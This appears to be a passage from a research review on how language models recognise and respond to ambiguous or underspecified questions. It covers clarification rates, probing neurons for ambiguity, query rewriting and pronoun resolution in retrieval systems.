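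The model can leave a vague time word as it is if it doesn't need to give a date or search a list, for example when a user mentions in passing that they "recently" moved house. For relative dates, *DyadMem* lets an agent keep the original words and add the date in brackets, as in "yesterday (2026-06-08)". The same format would suit an assumption about a vague word, such as "recently (since 1 September)", as long as the response makes clear that the date is the model's guess.

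*TRAVELER* cannot credit a response that gives the date and leaves the judgement to the user, because its yes/no questions give marks only for "yes" or "no".

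## Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

A model that answers an ambiguous question without comment may have missed the other readings, or it may be able to identify them but answer anyway. Su and Cardie tried to distinguish these possibilities by having models answer 1,000 AmbigQA questions and, in a separate task, judge whether the same questions were ambiguous.

The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. Each model did both tasks twice, once with only the question and once with Wikipedia passages retrieved for that question.

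### What the models did

Without passages, the models correctly answered an average of 54% of the clear questions and 46% of the ambiguous ones. With passages, they reached 67% and 55%, so the gap grew from 8 to 13 points. Su and Cardie suggest that passages can supply missing facts but not the user's intention. This is plausible, but the two groups of questions probably differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to ambiguity alone.

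When given no passages, seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest rate, at 86%, but only 0.3% of its responses contained a clarifying question and none contained a refusal. Across all ten models, the average rate of clarifying questions was 1.2%.

Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on about 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it also did so on about 5.4% of the clear ones. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have asked selectively. It asked for clarification on about 2.3% of the ambiguous questions and 0.2% of the clear ones, or roughly 13 questions compared with one.

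The judge model that sorted the answers had no category for hedging, so the answers may have acknowledged the ambiguity in other ways. Su and Cardie also write that in the first task the model "is asked to answer [the question] directly", so a model that answered was doing what the task required.

### How much the models recognised

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. GPT-4.1 judged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous but asked for clarification on only 0.3% of them. It also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so the 75.5% may overstate how well it recognises ambiguity.

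Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the scores on clear and ambiguous questions, so chance is 50%. The balanced accuracies in the table are calculated from Su and Cardie's figures, and all columns except the fifth are for questions without passages.

| Model | Clear questions judged clear | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with passages | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
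|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.6% | 54.8% | 62.2% | 67.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2% | 75.5% | 61.9% | 63.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 61.2% | 59.9% | 62.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 38.1% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 94.1% | 15.0% | 54.6% | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 38.4% | 68.7% | 53.6% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
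| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.5% | 65.2% | 52.4% | 51.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 68.0% | 52.4% | 56.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.8% | 69.7% | 50.8% | 58.4% | 1.9% |

Without passages, the best model scored 12 points above chance, and the average was 6 points above. With this many questions, a lead of up to about 3 points could be luck, so GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Qwen models may have been guessing. GPT-4 called almost every question clear, so its failure to ask for clarification can be explained without assuming that it recognised the ambiguity.

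Comparing the original questions with their disambiguated versions is fairer, because the subject stays the same. GPT-4.1 called 76% of the originals ambiguous and 52% of the disambiguated versions. All ten models had a balanced accuracy between 54% and 62% in telling the two apart. The models did respond to missing details, but they often called a question ambiguous even after annotators had rewritten it to have only one reading.

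The judging prompt may have encouraged this. It counted as ambiguous any question that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which covers a great many questions. Errors in AmbigQA's labels also partly explain the result. If a share *e* of the labels in each group is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the model's judgements, the model's measured lead over chance is its true lead multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With 13% of labels wrong, a measured 62% would correspond to a true score of about 66%, which is still far from reliable recognition.

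Suppose GPT-4.1 asked for clarification whenever it classified a question as ambiguous. If 20 of every 100 questions were ambiguous, it would request clarification on 15 of those and on about 41 of the 80 clear ones, so nearly three-quarters of its requests would be unnecessary. A model with this error rate may well irritate users less if it usually answers without asking.

Su and Cardie's appendix gives some evidence of what models do when they are allowed to decline to answer. They report accuracy under a setting labelled "refuse if ambiguous", but don't give the instruction's wording. GPT-4.1 still answered 52.0% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 53.2% before. It therefore answered at least 52% of them, although it had called only 24.5% of them clear in the judging task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, got 50.3% right, so it answered at least half.

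An earlier test, *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), led to a less favourable conclusion. Five models labelled queries of eight kinds as ambiguous or clear. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) did best, with an average accuracy of 54.3% over four styles of prompt, while the other four, all open models, averaged between 46% and 52%. Su and Cardie report a similar figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52.4%, so the two studies differ mainly in how they describe the result.

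Pronouns were especially hard. Two Llama 2 models scored exactly 50% on sentences from AmbiCoref, and their F1 scores show that they gave every sentence the same label. For queries that needed clarification, human raters found only about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful.

### Why retrieved documents make a question look answerable

On average, the models asked clarifying questions about 1.2% of ambiguous questions without passages in the input and 0.4% with them. Adding passages also made eight of the ten models better at recognising clear questions, but six became worse at recognising ambiguous ones. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 38% to 64% on clear questions and fell from 80% to 62% on ambiguous ones.

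A likely reason is that a retrieved passage usually covers only one reading. For "Who played Annie?", a search might return a page about the 1982 film, which names one actress. A model that checks whether the passages contain an answer will find one, even though another film has a different answer. Su and Cardie argue that if models had used the passages to look for other readings, they should have become better at spotting ambiguous questions. They conclude that the passages act mainly as a sign that the question has an answer.

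The table suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because balanced accuracy rose for nine of the ten models. AmbigQA counts a question as clear if annotators found only one answer on Wikipedia, so Wikipedia passages are evidence about the label. The models seem to have become somewhat better at telling clear questions from ambiguous ones and, in most cases, also more inclined to call any question clear.

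More searching doesn't necessarily resolve ambiguity, because a document can show that "Annie" has several film versions but not which one the user has in mind. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that when requests were incomplete, research agents searched more widely and found more new documents, but made no more use of retrieved documents in later searches. Fewer of their search terms came from the user's request, and more came from neither the request nor anything they had retrieved, so they were probably filling the gaps with their own assumptions.

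### A signal in a few neurons

A model's internal state could contain information about ambiguity that its explicit judgements don't reflect. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They gave each model ambiguous questions and disambiguated versions from AmbigQA and SituatedQA, and recorded the state of a middle layer before the model began its answer.

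This state consists of thousands of numbers for each token. The researchers averaged each number over all the tokens in the input, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the averages whether the question was ambiguous. On 2,000 new questions from each dataset, the probes were right 91% to 97% of the time. When the researchers prompted the same models to identify ambiguous questions, the models were right 47% to 60% of the time.

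The probes needed very few of the numbers, which the paper calls neurons. A single-neuron probe was right 90% to 97% of the time for Mistral and Gemma. For Llama, the probe needed three neurons to reach 89% on AmbigQA and 94% on SituatedQA. The same neurons mattered in both datasets.

Zhang and colleagues then changed those neurons while the models responded to 500 ambiguous AmbigQA questions that the models had previously answered directly. Llama now refused or asked for clarification in 52.0% of cases, Mistral in 18.0% and Gemma in 13.2%. Changing every neuron in the layer raised these rates to between 54% and 69%. The opposite change to the few neurons made the models answer 17% to 56% of the questions they had previously declined.

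The probe could have done well by detecting only question length, so these results may not show that the models register ambiguity and then ignore it. Annotators add words to disambiguate a question, which tends to make it longer. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" became "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" The paper reports no test with questions of equal length.

This is more of a concern because of which neurons are involved. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found that two of Llama's three neurons, 788 and 1384, have enormous values at the first token whatever the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Mistral's neuron, 2070, also has extreme values.

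Suppose a neuron has a fixed value *v* at the first token and values near zero elsewhere. Its average over *T* tokens is

*v*/*T*.

For neuron 788, *v* is about −300, so the average would be −30 for an input of 10 tokens and −20 for one of 15. The probe could predict the length from this number alone. That would also explain why a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, and why probes were accurate in the first few layers. This explanation is untested and may not apply to Gemma's neuron.

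The experiment that changed the neurons doesn't settle the matter, because the change may simply make the models more likely to refuse. The researchers' judge model accepted any refusal for lack of information, whether or not the response mentioned another reading. After the change, Gemma's response to a question about the current prime minister of Iraq was that it had no access to real-time information. The researchers didn't report how the same change affects answers to clear questions, or the effect of changing an equally small number of unrelated neurons.

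### People often guess too

People don't always ask about ambiguous wording either. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 dialogues from a Minecraft building game. One player, the architect, can see the target structure and gives instructions to the other, the builder, who places the blocks. The researchers found 40 ambiguous references of the kinds they examined, and only one had a clarifying question nearby that might concern the ambiguity.

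The players asked 182 clarifying questions, mostly about missing details of the task, such as a block's colour or direction. Many of the ambiguous references made no practical difference. For example, when an architect says "that's perfect", the builder can carry on without knowing exactly what "that" refers to.

Sometimes guessing did cause trouble. One architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one", and the builder chose the wrong one. After the architect pointed out the mistake, the builder fixed it and asked, "like that?" When the researchers gave a language model the same dialogue up to the architect's original instruction, it generated a question about which of two places the architect meant.

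Llama 3.3 70B asked five relevant questions about the 16 ambiguous references to objects or places in the game, while people asked none. The comparison favours the models, though, because they were told they "MUST include a question" if anything was unclear, and the required response format had a field for it.

A wrong guess does little harm in this game because the architect sees the block immediately. But someone who asks a chatbot for a figure and gets last year's may never notice. The human behaviour therefore doesn't justify silent guessing in general, but it does suggest that the rate of clarifying questions alone is a poor measure of understanding.

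### Models from 2026

Newer models can ask clarifying questions much more often, but how often they do depends heavily on the setting. The agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, which included GPT-5.4 with search tools, were not told to look for missing details. Most often, they gave no sign of noticing that any were missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

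Those assumptions didn't reliably help. In three of the four kinds of incomplete request, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed anything missing. The agents may have noticed mainly the most serious gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong, so stating the assumption may not have caused the extra loss.

Models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification, even when they have an explicit way to do so. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came about halfway through the work on average.

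Asking more often isn't always better. In *LHAW*, a judge model found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while the Gemini models asked for too little clarification in 31% of such trials.

The clearest sign that the setting matters comes from GPT-4.1, which was also given a test designed around clarification. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let 13 models ask a simulated user up to five rounds of questions before answering. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2 rounds, although it had asked for clarification on only 0.3% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.4 rounds and identified the intended reading 84% of the time. K2-V2, an open model, almost never asked and was right 39% of the time.

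Ta and colleagues kept only questions that were visibly ambiguous and had no overwhelmingly likely reading, so asking for clarification was more clearly appropriate than for many AmbigQA questions. Because every question was ambiguous, the results don't show whether the models would have answered clear questions without asking for clarification. None of these tests covers the newest models of late 2026.

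### Does training reward guessing?

Su and Cardie suggest that models answer ambiguous questions because training rewards it. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their responses. If raters prefer a confident answer to an admission of doubt, a model will learn to answer even when it could identify the ambiguity. *CLAMBER* offers a similar explanation for ChatGPT's tendency to label self-contradictory queries as clear. Neither study tested the idea by training a model.

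Test scores can encourage models to answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. If only one reference answer counts, a guess is sometimes marked correct but a clarifying question never is, so a model trained to maximise the score would never ask. This doesn't show that the rewards developers actually use work the same way.

There is better evidence that training can change the habit. After Ellinger and Groh trained a small model, it asked about most ambiguous pronouns. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only prompting either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail, so they designed a method that rewards models separately for asking at the right time and for asking something useful. Both studies suggest that rewards affect whether a model asks, but they don't establish that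 earlier rewards created the habit of answering, since training can change a habit whatever its cause.

Other explanations fit much of the same evidence. Su and Cardie's models had a task that called for an answer, and no user was there to reply to a clarifying question. GPT-4.1's behaviour in Ta and colleagues' test suggests that a different setting can overcome any reluctance to ask. Poor recognition also matters, because a model that can't tell ambiguous questions from clear ones can't ask selectively, however much its training rewards good clarifying questions.

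A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on human ratings, using the same ambiguous and clear questions. If training on ratings causes the problem, the trained model should ask for clarification on fewer ambiguous questions but still identify them about as well as before. Researchers could also check whether raters, or the reward models trained to imitate them, score a sensible clarifying question below a confident guess.

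## Rewriting the question before answering it

A system that seldom asks the user for clarification can still try to remove the ambiguity by rewriting the question before answering it. If a user asks "When did the museum open?" about a town with four museums, the system can change the question to "When did the railway museum open?" Reported results range from no benefit to more than double the accuracy, largely because experiments differ in where they get the added detail, in this case the word "railway".

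An informed rewrite takes the missing detail from a source that reveals what the user meant, such as the user, an annotator or the reference answer. In an unaided rewrite, a model infers the detail from the question, the conversation and its general knowledge. Both can produce the same sentence. Informed rewrites measure how much ambiguity hurts a model's performance, because they show how well it does when nobody has to guess. A chatbot that has only the user's messages can only make an unaided rewrite, which may get the user's meaning wrong.

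### How much of the loss a rewrite recovers

Let *a* be a model's accuracy on a set of ambiguous questions, *d* its accuracy when it gets the correctly disambiguated versions, and *r* its accuracy after the rewriting method under test. The share of the gap closed is

(*r* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*).

Suppose a model answers 50% of ambiguous questions correctly, and 70% when an annotator supplies the intended reading. If the model's own rewrites raise its accuracy to 56%, they close 6 of the 20 points, or 30% of the gap.

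The share of the gap closed can also be negative. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time when a rewrite picks the intended reading, and never when it picks another one. If 80% of the rewrites pick the intended reading, accuracy is 0.8 × 70%, the 56% above. If only 60% do, accuracy falls to 42%, below the 50% the model gets without rewrites, and the share is (42 − 50)/20, or −40%. To break even, the rewrites have to pick the intended reading 50/70 of the time, or about 71%.

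The threshold is so high because a model that answers the original question directly also settles on a reading, even if it never writes it down. In this example, that reading must already be right about 71% of the time. An unaided rewrite helps if the model chooses a reading more accurately when it has to spell it out, or if the explicit question is easier to answer for some other reason. It can hurt if it limits the model to one reading when a direct answer would have covered several.

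The guess can only improve so much. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, separate working out what the user wants from doing it:

P(response | context) = Σ P(response | intention) × P(intention | context),

where the sum runs over the things the user might want. A more capable model can improve the first factor. The second depends on the context, and Liu and colleagues argue that a larger model can't recover a detail the user left out. Rewriting doesn't get around this, because a rewrite made only from the context can't contain more information about the user than the context does.

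When users reword their own requests, they usually add information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* examines 203 pairs of first and final requests that three junior researchers put to a research agent. In 176 pairs, the final request included information missing from the first. The most common additions were limits on scope, such as a time period or place (45% of the 176), and precise technical terms (37%).

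### Supplying the intended reading

Comparing models' accuracy on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions and their disambiguated versions can easily mislead as a measure of how much ambiguity lowers accuracy. Of the ten models Su and Cardie tested, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did better on the disambiguated versions, and by no more than two points. Average accuracy fell from 46.2% on the original questions to 42.8% on the disambiguated ones, and from 54.6% to 47.5% when the models also had Wikipedia passages.

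These figures don't mean that clear questions are harder to answer, because the disambiguated versions include obscure readings, and questions with many readings count most in the average. The passages came from searches for the original questions, so they may say little about the rarer readings. For eight of the ten models, *d* is lower than *a*, so the share of the gap closed is meaningless. A fair comparison has to use the same reading and reference answer before and after the rewrite.

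Huang and colleagues kept the reference answer fixed but showed it to the model that rewrote the questions. GPT-4o answered questions rewritten by Gemini-2.5-Flash, and Gemini answered questions rewritten by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score for matching the words of the reference answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3% on Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, and from 24.4% to 41.6% on FRAMES. Gemini gained 11.2 and 9.4 points on the same two collections, but its score fell from 76.0% to 74.4% on TriviaQA, where most questions were already clear.

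The two models answered different rewrites, and Gemini's rewrites may have revealed more about the answers, so GPT-4o's larger gains don't show that ambiguity hurts its performance more. The rewriting also didn't always succeed, since the researchers' classifier still labelled about 14% to 36% of the new questions as underspecified.

Wallat and colleagues deleted the year from 1,000 questions about old news stories, then put it back in stages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

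| Form of the question | Command R+ | Gemma 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No year | 30.0 | 20.6 | 27.8 |
| "N years ago" at the end | 31.9 | 27.4 | 32.3 |
| Year at the end | 39.2 | 35.7 | 42.2 |
| Year at the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 43.5 |

The "up to 55%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the average relative gain from the first row to the last: 36% for Command R+, 72% for Gemma 2 and 56% for GPT-4. In percentage points, the models gained between 11 and 16. All of these gains required the year from the original question. Without it, a chatbot couldn't determine which year to add.

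Converting "17 years ago" to an explicit year is different, because any program with the right reference time can do the subtraction. This conversion alone added 7 to 10 points. The relative phrase already contained all the information needed to find the year, but it brought only 21% to 45% of the benefit of stating the year. So a rewrite can help without adding any information about the user, if it removes a calculation the model would otherwise have to do while recalling a fact.

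### Letting the model infer the reading

An older experiment tested both kinds of rewrite on the same questions. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2024), in *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rewrite 1,000 AmbigQA questions before answering them. One prompt asked for a question starting with "what" that specified the person, thing or period meant. The other asked the model to add background information. The models also answered versions that people had disambiguated, so it is possible to work out how much of the gap to those versions each kind of rewrite closed.

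The scores measure how similar in meaning the model's answer is to the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Question the model answered | GPT-4o | Gap closed | GPT-4o-mini | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.759 | 0% | 0.692 | 0% |
| Its own "what" version | 0.778 | 19% | 0.707 | 16% |
| Original with its own background | 0.789 | 30% | 0.710 | 20% |
| Disambiguated by people | 0.858 | 100% | 0.783 | 100% |

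A wrong year can look much like the right one, so a high similarity score doesn't mean an answer is correct. But if correct answers have one average similarity and wrong answers a lower one, the share of the gap closed is the same whether measured by similarity or accuracy, because it is a ratio of differences. On that assumption, the models' own rewrites improved accuracy by between a sixth and a third as much as the human versions did.

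Even this small gain may overstate the benefit of rewriting. Both rewriting prompts gave the current year as 2018, close to when people typed the questions into Google. The plain prompt had no date, so the date may account for some of the improvement. Also, 879 of the 1,000 questions had only one listed answer, so many of them may not have been ambiguous. The paper gives no margins of error, and GPT-4o-mini's score on original questions was 0.692 in this sample but 0.643 in another random sample of 1,000. Comparisons within one sample are more reliable than comparisons between samples, but a gain of 0.015 is still small.

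The version with added background was about 14 times as long as the original question, and Keluskar and colleagues found that incorrect background limited the scores. A simple rephrasing didn't have this problem because it adds less information that could be wrong.

### Rewriting prompts in real conversations

A conversation offers more clues than a single search query. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) looked for chatbot conversations in which a user's message showed dissatisfaction with the previous response. They had a model rewrite the prompt that had produced that response, using only the prompt and the conversation before it. The same model then answered the rewritten prompt, and GPT-4o judged whether the new response was better than the original.

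GPT-4o's new responses were better in 79.6% of cases and worse in 19.1%. Llama 3 8B's were better in only 36.5%.

The study doesn't show that unaided rewriting produced GPT-4o's strong result, because it didn't test GPT-4o on the original prompts. The researchers had picked out the logged responses because users disliked them, and GPT-4o might have beaten many of them simply by answering the original prompt again. The answering model clearly matters a lot. With Llama 3 8B still doing the rewriting, the share of better responses rose from 36.5% to 58.9% when GPT-4o wrote the answers. The judge also saw each rewritten prompt next to its response, so it could have rated a good answer to a wrongly guessed request as appropriate.

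The effect of conversation length is more informative, because the comparison has the same weakness in short and long conversations. GPT-4o-mini's responses were better than the logged ones in 68.2% of conversations with fewer than five turns and in 81.2% of longer ones. Three of the other four models also did better in longer conversations. Earlier messages may help a model infer what the user wants, but the logged responses may also have been worse in long conversations.

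The researchers checked 100 of the rewrites by hand and judged that 74% kept the user's intention more or less completely and another 21% kept it somewhat. They identified possible assumptions in 74 of the rewrites and rated 65% of these as very plausible. Some of GPT-4o's assumptions led to worse responses, such as that the user had the 2016 version of Excel, or that the sentence to revise was the last one in the text. Plausible assumptions weren't clearly linked to better responses. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that early in a conversation a model should ask a question instead of guessing.

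Some failures were unrelated to ambiguity. For instance, when a prompt began with "modify", the rewriting model sometimes made the change instead of rewording the prompt.

Every conversation in the study had already gone wrong, so the results don't show how often rewriting would spoil a prompt that was fine. Other work suggests that it could happen often. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) tested rewriting on searches of a financial question collection. The harm rate was 23.6% when the model was told to keep all technical terms and add no constraints, and 42.4% when it was free to expand and clarify. In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026), some rewrites of mathematics problems turned a correct answer into a wrong one because they shortened the problem and lost a necessary number or condition. A prompt that kept the original phrasing did less damage.

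A model could also use the user's earlier conversations, which may reveal some of the user's habits but not what the present question means. In Liu and colleagues' system, a mediator model rewrites the conversation as a complete request before passing it to the assistant. The mediator follows guidelines that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with complete prompts that had succeeded on the same tasks. Under one guideline, the mediator assumes that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it.

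Liu and colleagues report that this considerably reduced the losses in long conversations for several models. Both the tests and the failed and successful versions came from a benchmark with simulated users. Real people may have less consistent habits, and knowing that someone usually wants short answers doesn't reveal which museum they mean today.

### Questions about images

People often photograph something and ask "How do I do this?" In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with images from Korean online communities. GPT-5.1 used the image and web search to rewrite each question, replacing words such as "this" and "here" with descriptions. Three people then checked the rewrites and corrected them where necessary. In one example, a user asked whether there were any baby dragons besides "those 3". The rewrite named the game, *Genshin Impact*,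 and the quest in which the dragons appear.

The score is the average percentage of checklist points that a response covers. The researchers tried web search with only two of the models in the table.

| Model | Original | Original with search | Rewritten | Rewritten with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.2 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | – | 56.7 | – |
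| GPT-5 nano | 21.2 | – | 43.0 | – |

These rewrites don't fully fit either kind. Much of what they added was already visible in the picture given to the answering model. But recognising the game or object took a strong model, web search and human checkers, so the gains partly measure how much better they were at this than the model under test. That would explain why GPT-5 nano, the weakest of the four, gained 21.7 points. In a small test with 100 English questions, it gained only 3.2 points, but it started at 44.4%, more than twice its score on the Korean originals. Its main difficulty with the Korean questions may have been recognising what the pictures showed.

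Choi and colleagues conclude that web search can't compensate for what users leave out, because the original questions with search still scored lower than the rewritten ones without it. But the difference is only about two points. Search alone closed 79% of the gap between the original and rewritten questions for GPT-5, and 75% for GPT-5 mini. Some of this gain may come from the facts search supplies rather than from resolving the ambiguity, though a user who gets most of the benefit may not care which.

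### Rewriting exam questions

The largest improvement was on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2026) used a set of the test's chemistry and biology questions for which experts had found supporting literature. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on these questions rose from 13.9% to 37.2% after gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, rewrote them.

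The paper attributes the gain to clearer questions and describes the rewrites as based on "answer-free context", meaning background that doesn't contain the answer. To make this background, the researchers took passages that supported the correct answer and had gpt-oss-120b delete the information that gave it away, changing as little else as possible. The remaining text still came from a source chosen because it answered the question. A search engine that failed to find the answer might not return anything as relevant.

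The rewriting model also received the correct answer, with instructions to fill in background and state hidden assumptions without revealing it. A judge model discarded any rewrite that seemed to give away more than the original question. These precautions may well have kept the answer itself out of the new questions, but the rewriting model could still have used it to choose details that lead to it.

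In one of the paper's examples, from an older collection of questions, the original question asks what kind of lasers use crystals of zinc sulfide. "Kind" could refer to the laser's power, its design or the light it produces. The rewritten question asks which part of the electromagnetic spectrum these lasers operate in. The answer-free passage mentions only that such crystals "are used in lasers", so the rewriting model most likely drew on the answer. The rewrite did remove an ambiguity, but a chatbot with only the question and the passage would have had to guess which meaning was intended.

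### Was the separate rewriting step responsible?

Majurski and Matuszek tested 19 models on the exam questions and various other collections. Average accuracy on the rewritten questions was 13.0 points higher than on the originals and 13.5 points higher than on the originals preceded by the answer-free passage, so the passage alone didn't help on average. The improvement disappeared when models rewrote and answered the question in a single step. The researchers suggest that interpreting a question and answering it interfere with each other when a model does both at once.

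That may be true, but the separate rewriting model had seen the correct answer. The models that answered with the passage in front had not, and those that rewrote and answered in one step presumably hadn't either, since that would have defeated the purpose of the test. The comparison therefore changed two things at once. To find out whether the separate step matters, the researchers would have to repeat the comparison with a rewriting model that doesn't know the answer.

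They also found that the rewritten questions were closer in meaning to the passages than the originals were. This closer similarity accompanied higher accuracy in 91% of the combinations of model and question set. However, a question that borrows details from a passage will resemble it whether those details clarify the question or supply facts that help answer it.

On Humanity's Last Exam and the question sets the researchers generated from recent documents, the separate rewriting step had no consistent advantage over putting the passage in front of the original question. The researchers suggest that harder questions benefit more from the full passage than from a condensed version. If so, the models needed the background knowledge at least as much as clearer wording. Experts wrote the exam questions to have a single correct answer, so they were probably less ambiguous than ordinary searches.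 The rise from 14% to 37% is a real effect of the added text, but it is a poor estimate of how much ambiguity hurts performance.

Models scored 8.8 points higher on average when given the rewritten question and the passage than when given the original question and the passage. The combination also lowered accuracy on fewer collections than the rewritten question alone did.

### What a correct rewrite leaves unsolved

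A correct rewrite settles which question the model should answer, but the model may lack the information to answer it. A precise question can even make this gap more visible, because the model can no longer choose whichever reading it has information about. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to answer 0.2% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions but 4.4% of the disambiguated versions.

Six models answered all 653 Korean image questions, and 81% of their responses fell short of full marks. With the rewritten questions, the share fell to 72%. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attributed 79.8% of these remaining failures to faulty reasoning, 19.0% to missing knowledge about Korea and 1.2% to problems with the Korean language. For example, models identified orange bags beside a rural road as safety markers or wasp traps, but they were sandbags for winter snow. In the English test, only 2.7% of the remaining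 errors came from missing cultural knowledge.

"Reasoning" was a very broad category because the judge had only three causes to choose from. The judge also sorted failures by type, and responses that referred to the wrong part of the image rose from 5.2% of failures to 16.6% after rewriting. Most of these were not new failures, as 87% had already fallen short with the original question, mostly because they left out required facts. Specifying what to look at made it clear that the model was using the wrong part of the image.

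*When to Vote, When to Rewrite* found that rewriting a math problem helped when the model had overlooked a condition the problem only implied. Rewriting didn't help when the model made an arithmetic mistake, lost track of an intermediate result or gave its answer in the wrong format.

Search can supply some of the missing knowledge. It raised GPT-5's score on the rewritten image questions by a further 2.1 points and GPT-5 mini's by 3.7. Both gains were smaller than those on the original questions, probably because the rewrites already contained some of what a search would have found.

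## Replacing pronouns with names in retrieval systems

When a user asks "How much does it cost?" during a conversation about a museum, the museum's name is usually a few lines up. The system can replace "it" with that name, whereas rewriting a standalone question often requires guessing. Adding the name is especially important if the system searches for documents before answering, because some systems search with only the latest question.

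A search program ranks passages by how well their words or meaning match the question. To compare meanings, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. The question "How much does it cost?" doesn't name the product, so it matches any page that gives a price. A passage from the middle of a biography may also rank low in a search for the subject's name if it calls her only "she". A system can therefore replace pronouns with names in the question, the documents, or both.

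### From a follow-up question to an answer

*Dialogue-RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of English and Chinese conversations for testing this kind of search. In one conversation, the user asks what the Athar Jamad Mosque in India is known for, then who built it, then "How long did the construction take?" The last question leaves out the mosque's name without using a pronoun in its place, but the effect on a search is the same.

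| | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Search text | "How long did the construction take?" | "How long did the construction of the Athar Jamad Mosque take?" |
| Top three passages | An unfinished building project, a set of large gates, a bridge in Novi Sad | The mosque's own page, then two passages about other mosques |
| Model's answer | About 48 months, for "the bridge" | 44 years, from 1860 to 1904 |

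The second answer is correct. The first isn't supported by the three passages its search found, none of which mentions 48 months. The top passage from that search shows that documents can have unclear references too. It begins "The work was suspended several times" and never names the project.

### Rewriting follow-up questions

Across the benchmark, searching with the original questions found the right document 37.8% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the rewritten questions.

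Li and colleagues also tested rewriting with and without a search, which helps show where the benefit comes from. The scores below measure how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. They are low partly because a full-sentence answer shares few words with a short reference, so only the differences between scores are informative.

| Answering model | No search, original | No search, rewritten | Search, original | Search, rewritten |
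|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 9.6 | 10.2 | 17.9 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0 | 14.3 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.1 | 12.4 | 18.1 | 25.4 |

Rewriting added less than one point without a search and about seven or eight points with one, so most of the gain came from finding better documents. But the results without a search are a weak test of whether clearer questions are easier to answer, because a model that has never learned how long the mosque took to build can't answer even a clear question about it. A better test would give the model the right document along with the original question.

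Not every study finds an improvement. *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods* (2026) covers eight collections of conversations, including two on which Li and colleagues report clear gains. Rewriting changed only two of the sixteen search scores, each by 0.1 points, which suggests that the rewritten searches were almost the same as the originals. The rewriter may have left most questions unchanged, or the ordinary search may already have included the earlier conversation.

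*Could You Elaborate?* (Markowski, Wojtasik and colleagues, 2026) compares rewriting methods on 310 conversations in Polish about university rules. Language models wrote the conversations and people checked them. In one, after asking about internships, a user asks, "Is it mandatory at the undergraduate level?" The reference rewrite not only replaces the pronoun with the professional internship but also uses "first-cycle", the official term for undergraduate study.

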